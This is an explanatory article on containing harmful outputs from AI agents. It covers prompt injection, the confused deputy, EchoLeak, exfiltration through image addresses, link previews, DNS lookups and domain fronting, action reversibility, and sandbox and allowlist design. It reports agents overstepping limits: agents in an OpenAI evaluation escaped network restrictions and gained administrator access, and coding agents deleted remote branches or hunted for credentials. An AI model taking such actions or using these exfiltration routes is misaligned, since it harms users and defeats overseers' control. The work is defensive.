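# Containing a harmful output after it has left the model in agent pipelines

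## How a model's output becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that it can read files, run commands, send requests and change records in other systems. The model produces only text. The software shows some of that text to the user as an answer, but turns much of it into commands, file edits, messages to colleagues or instructions to other agents. Containment means stopping a harmful output after the model has written it but before it takes effect, and limiting the damage when that fails. Most of its ideas come from computer security, where engineers have studied how to run untrusted programs since at least the early 1970s.

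### The agent loop

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine, is a good example because one of its engineers describes its loop in detail in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request, for example to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Each tool on the list has a name, a short description and a set of parameters. For the shell tool, which runs commands, the parameters include the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit.

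The model then returns either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a small structured record. In Bolin's example, it has the type "function_call", the name "shell", and arguments that hold a directory and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Nothing happens on the user's machine until the software parses the record and runs the command. The software then appends the output to the prompt, with an identifier that ties it to the call, and the model produces its next output from the longer prompt. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call, and a single request can take hundreds of calls.

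Ordinary software runs between the record and the execution of the command, and a builder can add a check, a delay or a barrier there. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes tool calls as the place where model text becomes a system action. One drawback of the loop is that the contents of the README file go into the same prompt as the user's request, so the model's next output may depend on either.

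An *effect* is a change outside the agent, such as a file written, a request sent or a payment made. A *source* is where data enters, and a *sink* is where data or an action leaves with consequences. Teaching slides from UT Austin (2026) list emails, web pages, software dependencies and stale files among the untrusted sources, and the shell, the network and cloud services among the dangerous sinks. The *pipeline* is the chain of models, tools, memory and other agents that a task passes through. In a long pipeline, one agent's sink is often another agent's source, as when the first writes a note to a shared folder and the second reads it.

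### Where harmful outputs come from

The most studied origin of harmful outputs is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Record describes a simple case in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so filters have fewer telltale phrases to detect.

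An agent can take a harmful action by mistake, without any attacker involved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March 2026 account of its coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name on the cluster and tried to delete it. Anthropic distinguishes these honest mistakes from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by searching configuration files for other credentials after a login error.

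Finally, a model may pursue something its user did not ask for. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several American universities and other companies, discusses an incident that is harder to classify. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between separate sandboxes and get around network restrictions. They then compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, and they were working on their evaluation tasks at the time, so the incident could be called misalignment or overeagerness on a very large scale.

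A harmful action can be contained without settling that argument. Sending a file of passwords to an unknown address is wrong whether a web page, a misunderstanding or a strange goal caused it, and Anthropic blocks the action in all its categories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same position, and adds that a prohibited action blocked before execution does not count as a security violation.

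The cause of a harmful action still matters, because even when a defence can block the action whatever its cause, its ability to recognise the action as harmful may depend on that cause. The software developer Simon Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about prompt injection, with good reason, since accidents do not adapt to the defence. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent inside a virtual machine and checks everything that crosses the boundary. It guarantees that no effect gets out unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile, provided the isolation holds. But its method for deciding which effects to release assumes a less hostile agent, one that does not deliberately disguise the data it sends.

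### First-line defences and what they leave over

First-line defences are meant to keep the model from producing harmful output. Developers train models to prioritise the user's instructions, add prompts that mark outside text as mere data, and filter incoming content. Second-line defences limit what a harmful output can do once the model has produced it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains why the first line of defence lets some attacks through. In SQL injection, an old attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one stream of tokens and predicts the next. Training, markers and detectors all impose a distinction between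 instructions and data on a technology that has none. The centre therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports, and recommends reducing its likelihood and impact.

Most measurements of this remainder use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each goal is paired with every user task in the same environment, which makes 629 cases. In each case, the attacker's text sits in something the agent has to read for its task. A program then checks what changed in the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model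 as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The *attack success rate* is the share of these cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. Neither figure means much alone, since an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Hempel and colleagues cite a published result for an injection detector with an attack success rate of 0.9% and a benign utility of zero on AgentDyn, a later benchmark of open-ended tasks.

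Hempel and colleagues also ran several first-line defences on AgentDojo itself, with these results:

| Defence | GPT-4.1: attack success | GPT-4.1: benign utility | Qwen3.6-35B: attack success | Qwen3.6-35B: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Marking outside text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% | 30.8% | 83.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 14.4% | 86.3% |
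| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 2.9% | 50.5% |

Repeating the task adds almost no overhead. It halved the attack success rate on one of the two models but did very little on the other, so first-line measures are worth having. The detector worked on both models but cut useful work by roughly half.

These results are for GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to a current model. They also cover only one stock attack, a fixed message telling the agent to do the malicious task first, which makes the defence look stronger than it would against attacks designed to beat it. *AutoDojo* (2026) builds on the same tasks but generates attacks against each defence. Using a smaller model as the agent, Hempel and colleagues report that 15.4% of these attacks still got past the detector. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a filter lets through one attempt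 in a hundred, someone with 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

AgentDojo has other limits that affect score comparisons. Its size varies by version. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a training method against injection, counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1, with all the added cases in the office suite. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for all-or-nothing scoring and for tasks in which the next step rarely depends on what the agent finds. Such tasks favour defences that fix a plan in advance. Every AgentDojo attack is an injection, so the attack success rate does not measure errors the model makes without an attack. Input filters do not help with those errors either, because there is no hostile input to find.

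### The reference monitor

The standard design for a second-line check dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them might be malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do.

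Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if the program can alter it. It must run on every access, and any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own region of memory, but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and test completely.

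*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same scheme to agents, treating the model as the hostile program. The monitor may consist of several parts, such as a network proxy and a gateway for tool calls, as long as together they see every relevant action. The incident at OpenAI shows how easily that condition fails. The sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the package service could still send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf. The size requirement is also hard to meet. Many products use a second language model to approve actions, which may catch many harmful ones, but nobody can specify exactly what that model will permit or prove that it will do so consistently.

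### The confused deputy

A monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements can still approve a harmful action. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

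Every permission check had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which it was using for each file. A component like this, which someone can trick into misusing authority it legitimately holds, is called a *confused deputy*. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having that token.

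An agent has a worse version of the compiler's confused deputy problem. It acts with its user's authority while reading text from strangers, and a programmer cannot label the two as separate arguments inside the model. The NCSC therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can work for an attacker without exceeding its permissions, so a monitor that checks only whether the agent may send email will allow emails sent on the attacker's behalf.

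### An incident-response agent

Chen and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. An agent is investigating why a company's service has gone down. It reads the application logs, which contain an API key, a secret string that lets its holder use another service. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and drafts a Slack message for the engineers on call.

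Each of these steps is reasonable, since diagnosing an outage requires the logs, shell commands are routine, and the engineers need to know. But material from a log containing a secret has passed into a summary, and then into a message to a service that another company runs. If that material includes the key, the key may leave the company as soon as the message is sent. An attacker can use the same path. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a close variant in which an instruction planted in a log file makes a debugging agent add credentials to a report that it emails to a teammate.

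Scanning the outgoing message for the key would catch a literal copy, but it could miss a key that the agent had encoded or split across two lines, and it would need a description of the key to match against. Inspecting the Slack call more closely does not help either, because the permission to post in the channel and the purpose are the same in a harmless run and a harmful one. Chen and colleagues point out that when two such runs look identical to a mechanism, it cannot reliably tell which one to stop. To refuse the right message, a check needs a record, before the message leaves, that the summary came from a log with a key in it. Information-flow control keeps this kind of record by labelling data.

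## Choosing where to stop a bad output

In the outage example, Slack is one of several ways the API key could leave the company. The agent could also put the key in a shell command, in the note on how to fix the problem, or in the address of a web page it looks up. A check on the Slack tool wouldn't catch those, so a builder needs to list every way the key could get out before deciding where to put a check.

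### Listing the exits

The list of tools in the agent's prompt is the place to start looking for ways output can leave, but it is incomplete because the software around the agent can also send output elsewhere. For example, a synchronised folder copies new files to a cloud service without a tool call. It helps to note what acts on the output at each of these points, since that largely determines how much harm the output can do and which component could stop it.

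| Exit | What acts on the output | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The operating system | One command can start a script that uses several other exits |
| File write | Any person or program that opens the file later | Some files, such as build scripts, run automatically |
| Network request | The server at the other end | The address can carry data, even if the agent only wants to read a page |
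| Message | The recipient and the messaging service | The service may open links in the message to show a preview |
| Stored memory | A later session of the same agent | The harm may come weeks later, when the original source is no longer in the prompt |
| Hand-off to another agent | The other agent's model and tools | The second agent may have wider permissions |
| Text shown to a user | The chat window, then the reader | The window may load images by itself |

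Web searches and page fetches can send data out, but they are easy to mistake for steps that only bring information in. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a browser sends the full address to the website, and that websites commonly log it. If an agent opens an address containing a customer's name, it sends that name to the site's owner.

No list of the ways information can leave a pipeline will be complete. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a tool whose use an attacker can observe from outside. The agent can leak one bit by either calling the tool or not. Stealing a long document this way would take an enormous number of calls, but a short key might need only a few hundred.

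### How a chat window makes network requests

In most chat windows, the model can display an image by writing a short piece of notation that contains only the image's address. To show the image, the window has to request it from the server at that address. If an injected instruction has led the model to write private data into the address, the window sends that data to the server as soon as the answer appears. An ordinary link can leak data the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

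Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that its author reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In May of that year, Microsoft dealt with it in Bing Chat through a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a browser may load material for a page.

Many messaging apps fetch a preview of any link in a message, and PromptArmor notes that this makes the same kind of request as a click. If the outage agent posted a link with the key inside it, the key could reach the link's owner even if everyone in the Slack channel were trustworthy. An app that posts to Slack can fix this by switching off previews for its own messages, as Willison (2024) reports.

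### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, disguised as normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image.

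Three safeguards should have prevented this. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, but the wording of the email got past it. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but recognised only one of the ways to write them. A content security policy stopped the browser from contacting unknown domains, but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, including the attacker's.

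Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The content security policy was deterministic and worked as designed, since the browser contacted only domains on the list. But that guarantee was too narrow, because putting a service on an allowlist also allows everything the service will do on request. This is how the package service in the OpenAI incident became a way out.

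Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw in June, with no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral also mention reported changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and options that restrict Copilot's use of external communications. A later control works at the source by letting administrators stop Copilot from processing external email, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026). This is a much blunter measure, since a sales team presumably wants Copilot's help with customer emails.

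The customer cannot always see where data leaves the system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users had connected it to Gmail. The request came from the service's side, so monitoring on the user's browser and the company's devices could miss it entirely. Only the provider could have added a check on the service's side.

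OpenAI now has two defences at such exits. Safe Url checks whether the assistant would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, OpenAI either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, closes exits regardless of what would go through them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also removes most of what makes the product an agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists the loss of agent mode, deep research, image retrieval, file downloads and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. Injections can still hijack the model, but they have far fewer ways to get data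 out.

### Five points at which to decide

A builder who wants to keep an output channel open has to decide when to check what passes through it. Chen and colleagues sort existing defences into five stages, which differ in the evidence available and in what a check can still prevent.

A check that runs before planning can use only the prompt and the incoming text. Blocking at this stage leaves nothing to undo because nothing has happened yet, but there is also no action to judge. In the outage case, the input would be a routine request and a log file, and there would be no good reason to block either. EchoLeak's classifier ran at this stage. A check at the tool call can use the tool's name and arguments, such as a channel and the text of a message, but it usually lacks the history that would show where the text came from.

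During execution, a sandbox or operating system can observe the files a program opens and the addresses it contacts. Before release, the action is fully prepared but has not taken effect, so a check can examine the finished message together with any record of the data used to produce it. Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, makes its decision at this stage. After the action takes effect, the most evidence is available because logs record what happened, but only repair and disclosure are still possible.

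Later checks generally have better evidence to work from but can prevent less harm. For an external action, this makes it attractive to check just before release, provided the software waits for the check to finish. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a since-patched flaw in Copilot in which the step that made the output safe ran only after the browser had begun displaying the answer, and by then the request had already been sent.

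### The tool call and the isolation boundary

Most builders will choose between checking the tool call and checking at the boundary of an isolated environment. The tool call is easier to check because it already passes through the agent's software in a structured form with a clear meaning. If a call would refund a customer $900, for example, a rule can compare that amount with a limit. At a network boundary, the same refund is an encrypted connection to a payment company and looks like every other refund.

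*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a check of this type, which compares each proposed action with 170 rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send for review. The same shell command can be written in many ways, so the software first rewrites disguised commands into plainer forms. It also looks for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it to a server. Without a language model, a decision typically takes a few milliseconds. The software gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang wrote for it and in 96.7% of a further 630, though Yang had patched the rules before the second result. It was right on about 93% of disguised shell commands, which is useful against accidents, but an attacker who can keep trying will probably find a command that it misjudges.

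Scripts are a more basic problem. An agent can write a program to a file in one call and run it in the next, and the second call may contain only the file's name. The check could read the file first, but the program might download more code or assemble a command while it runs. No procedure can work out what every program will do from its text alone.

A boundary check avoids this problem because it doesn't need to understand the program. A script in any language has to go through the operating system or virtual machine, where the KAIROS monitor sits, to change a file outside the boundary or open a connection. But the check relies only on information about files and connections. In Yang's example, an agent sends out a customer database through a web connection it is allowed to use, without breaking its sandbox's rules. The boundary also has to surround whatever performs the action, so a sandbox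 on a laptop has no effect on a tool that runs on another company's servers.

An agent that can run code needs a boundary even if its tool calls are checked. An agent with a dozen narrow tools and no shell may need only the tool-call checks, as long as the tools do only what their descriptions say. Many agents have both a shell and access to payments or messages, and for them the boundary and the tool-call checks serve different purposes.

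### Output filters

Companies already use data-loss prevention software to scan outgoing emails and files for sensitive material, and it can also scan an agent's output. It looks for known patterns, such as the format of an API key or a card number, and removes the match or blocks the message. This works well for the most ordinary accident, in which the outage agent pastes a log line containing a key into Slack.

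Such a scanner can miss encoded or split keys, and Chen and colleagues also call it fragile against summaries and against disclosures spread over several turns. A summary of a confidential merger plan, for example, may share no distinctive phrase with the plan. To catch encodings, Reddy and Gujral suggest flagging strings that look random, but incident reports contain many harmless ones, such as software version and server identifiers.

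Restricting the form of the output is often more reliable than searching its content. A chat window that accepts only plain text will not load an image, so nobody has to spot a secret hidden in the image's address. Microsoft lists removing unnecessary routes by which data can leave among Copilot's defences, along with requiring users to start or approve actions such as sending an email. Where a route must carry free text, as with Slack, a scanner is still worth having but will miss some leaks.

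### Forbidden effects behind correct outputs

Some harm never appears in the output. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using programs that agents find and run to complete a task. A malicious copy of an OpenAI tool on Hugging Face prompted the work. The original tool removes personal information from documents, and the copy offered the same function but also installed software that steals information.

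In each trial, the agent received an ordinary request, such as redacting a document or transcribing a recording, and a choice of three similar programs. All three produced the same correct result, but one, a "functional counterfeit", also did one thing the task did not permit. Depending on the task, it sent out a signal that stood in for stolen data, wrote outside its folder or read an unrelated file. The agent could inspect all the code before running anything. Xu and colleagues then scored each trial twice, once by comparing the result with the expected one and once by checking the sandbox's log to see which program ran and what it did.

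In the main experiment with four models, all 180 results were correct, but 27 of the runs had a forbidden effect. All 27 were among the 60 runs that listed the counterfeit first, and in each of the 27 the agent had inspected only one program. When the researchers told agents to compare all three programs, the count in matched trials fell from 27 out of 60 to zero.

Comparison helped less when the harmful code was deeper in the program's dependencies, and it made almost no difference on two new tasks (26 of 60 runs without it, 25 of 60 with it). In a larger test of 20 model releases, agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 trials, all of which produced a correct result. Seven releases, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never chose it in that test. But when the researchers removed the harmless alternatives, the same seven ran it in 55 of 175 trials. They seem to have avoided it earlier because they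 had something better to pick, not because they refused bad software.

These percentages don't show how common the problem is in practice, because Xu and colleagues planted a counterfeit in all of these trials. But their argument about output checks doesn't depend on the rate. It extends the outage example's point, that runs can look identical, to finished results. If equal numbers of harmless and harmful runs produce the same result, a judge given only the request, the input and the result can do no better than chance, however capable it is.

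A record of what the program did solves this, which is a strong argument for a check during execution. But Xu and colleagues had to define the forbidden effects for each task in advance, and someone has to do the same for a real pipeline. For example, a program that looks up research papers may need a network connection, which a document redactor should not open.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

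Checking everything with equal care would take a lot of resources. One way to set priorities is to ask what happens if the check is wrong. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. Some are exactly undoable, such as creating a file that the agent can delete. Others are compensable, meaning that they cannot be exactly reversed but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays a fee. The rest, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, are irreversible.

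The outage agent's actions fall into these classes roughly as follows:

| Action | Class | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | No change | The logs stay on the company's systems |
| Run commands to summarise failures | No change | Only if the commands do nothing except read |
| Write the note on how to fix them | Exactly undoable | The old version survives and nobody has acted on the new one |
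| Draft the Slack message | Exactly undoable | The draft stays inside the agent's software |
| Send a message with a wrong diagnosis | Compensable | The agent can post a correction |
| Send a message containing the API key | Irreversible | The company can cancel the key, but cannot undo what someone has already done with it |

The two Slack messages use the same tool but fall in different classes, so the class depends on the content as well as the tool. This explains why papers appear to disagree about sent messages. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in its most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is the safer default for a gate that has not determined whether the message contains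 a secret.

Waghmare and Sufi also set a stricter test for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without outside help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. About 62% changed nothing, but 115 of the 203 that changed something were in the irreversible class. These ratings are drafts and rather shaky. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original, and most of the others were more severe.

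The same work offers some evidence for treating web requests as exits. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have required approval for that action in 18 cases. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks, once the agent had read other data, would have required approval in all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. Nobody approved or refused actions in the replay, so it shows where the rule would have paused an agent, not how many attacks it would have prevented.

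Customers often want actions that are hard to reverse, so a usable check has to decide whether a particular payment or message is the right one, rather than refuse every action that cannot be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocks changes for which it cannot find a good enough recovery path, using simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business, and the strongest airline agent's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so they may understate the gate's value.

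## Running the agent's commands in a sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. An agent that can run code needs this boundary. The protection depends on how well the sandbox separates the program from the *host*, the machine it runs on, and on what access the builder allows.

### Four grades of isolation

A program opens files and network connections by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a kernel bug can escape most restrictions. The grades of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can access.

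The lightest kind of sandbox runs the program as an ordinary process on the host and has the kernel block some of its requests. Bubblewrap and Landlock do this on Linux, and Seatbelt does it on macOS. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a sandbox of this kind that runs a trivial command in about 6 milliseconds, roughly 5 more than without the sandbox. Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast inside as outside. Rules that need a decision for each network message raised the time for a round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible for an agent that waits a second for its model.

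A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, but those processes still use the host's kernel. On the same workstation, Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the trivial command, and Redis in Docker reached about 76% of its normal throughput. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates a container's strength as dependent on its setup. Its hardened example removes administrator privileges, makes the system files read-only, cuts off the network, and caps memory and the number of processes. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, but the builder has to turn on most of the other restrictions.

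gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent's code and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself, so an attacker has to break gVisor first and then has only limited access to the real kernel. The cost depends on the work. Anthropic gives almost no slowdown for pure computation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 in the worst cases, where a program constantly opens and closes files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports 2–5 extra milliseconds per new connection and 20–40% slower sequential reads, against 500–3,000 milliseconds for the model to respond. Those costs hardly matter for an agent that mostly waits for its model, but a large software build could suffer badly.

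A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual simulated devices removed. It has its own kernel, so a bug in that kernel does not directly expose the host. The microVM still shares the host's processor and relies on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Anthropic warns that hypervisors can have bugs too, so virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor. Firecracker, a common choice, starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory for each one.

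| Grade | What the agent's code shares with the host | Approximate start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | None measurable for Redis under Sandlock |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | 300 ms | About a quarter of Redis throughput |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a much narrower interface | 200 ms | Small for computation, large for heavy file use |
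| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The processor and hypervisor | 100 ms | Under 5 MiB of memory; Anthropic rates the overall overhead as high |

The start-up figures are from Wang and Zheng, who benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other figures are rougher. Even so, the microVM starts faster than the container, so start-up time alone is a poor reason to accept weaker isolation. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a new container for each would take several seconds in total. Keeping one environment open for the whole task avoids most of this delay.

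Boot times also leave out much of the wait for a usable sandbox. *Readie* (2026) attributes the slow start-up of existing code sandboxes to loading packages and data, and shortens it with ready-made snapshots. On a developer's laptop, missing features may be a bigger obstacle than speed. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 of 23 capability tests, and the other three each passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the benchmark, so its own score deserves some caution.

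Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM rather than their own tool when customers who don't trust each other run code on the same machine. A restricted process is a reasonable choice for a developer's own work, where a careless command or a malicious package is a more likely danger than a kernel exploit, which few attackers would use on one laptop.

### Files the agent can read and write

Most setups let the agent write only in one project folder. Reading needs limits too, because credentials are often stored in ordinary files. Anthropic warns that even a read-only project folder can expose API keys in `.env` files, and advises builders to copy in only the source files the agent needs. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a looser default for Claude Code, in which commands can write only in the working directory but can read most of the computer, unless the user denies access to the home folder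 and allows only the project.

Some files inside the project also need protection. Git, the version-control system, runs scripts from the `.git/hooks` folder when a developer saves or shares changes. If an agent writes a script there, the script may run days later with the developer's full permissions, outside any sandbox. Codex therefore keeps the `.git` folder and its own configuration folders read-only even when the rest of the project is writable, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains.

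Claude Code's sandbox runtime, which can wrap the whole agent, also blocks writes to Git hooks and shell start-up files. On Linux, however, it sets its list of protected files at launch. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the list does not cover a repository the agent downloads during the session, and tells users to review what the session created.

A stricter design never lets the agent touch the real project. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) copies the project into a microVM without its Git folder or credential files. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and a separate program that the agent cannot reach must approve every file before any are written to the developer's copy. This helps with the hook problem, though the approving program still needs sensible rules about which files to accept.

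### The network allowlist

The sandbox usually starts with no network connection. The builder then adds a single exit, a local socket leading to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks each requested domain against an allowlist. File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with an open network could send out any SSH keys it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to gain a network connection.

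Codex has several rules worth copying. A rule denying a domain overrides any rule allowing it, and domain names that resolve to private addresses stay blocked, so the agent cannot reach the company's internal services through a harmless-looking name. But these rules work only when the user turns on the proxy feature. If the user gives commands network access without it, the agent can connect to anything.

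An allowlist can also miss data leaked through name lookups. Before contacting a website, a computer looks up the site's name on other servers, and that name can contain data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code that let an injected instruction leak secrets through these lookups using `ping`, a network test command that Claude Code allowed without approval. Ghosh gives the microVM no network card and looks up names on the host, so code inside the microVM cannot make these lookups.

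Encryption is another difficulty because Claude Code's built-in proxy can read the domain name a program supplies, but not the contents of the encrypted connection. A program can use domain fronting to name an allowed site and reach a different one hosted by the same provider. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but the builder has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox and maintain a component that can read everything the agent sends.

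### Keeping credentials outside

An agent that can read a key can send it to any address the network rules allow. Anthropic therefore recommends leaving keys outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy adds it on the way out. In Tracekit Box, the agent has only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in one specified part of requests to specified hosts. The proxy also removes the key from replies it can read, since some services repeat what they receive.

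Claude Code's web version keeps the real GitHub token out of the agent's environment, which has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real token. Codex's cloud version provides secrets during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

These arrangements prevent theft of the key, but the agent can still use it. If the proxy attaches a payment key to every request to a payment company, a hijacked agent can order a payment without seeing the key, which is the confused deputy problem again. The branch check helps because it limits what the agent can do with the access it has been given.

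### A fresh environment for each task

Creating a new environment for each task stops files, stolen data and planted instructions from reaching the next task. Tracekit Box starts a microVM for every task. Codex's cloud version allows network access during setup to install the packages the user has specified, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. The drawback is that an offline agent cannot fetch another package if it needs one partway through the task.

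### How much of the agent the sandbox covers

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025 and reported that it had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without asking for approval, so users have fewer chances to approve something out of habit. Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for attacks or accidents prevented.

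Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start. The file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and external tool servers run on the host without restrictions. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends putting the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

Two of the documented defaults also favour convenience. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside. Administrators can switch off both behaviours, and should do so if they rely on the sandbox for security.

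Codex's local version uses similar operating-system restrictions. By default, the agent has no network access, can write only to the workspace, and must ask before going beyond these limits. For its own staff, OpenAI allows the network destinations it expects Codex to need and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

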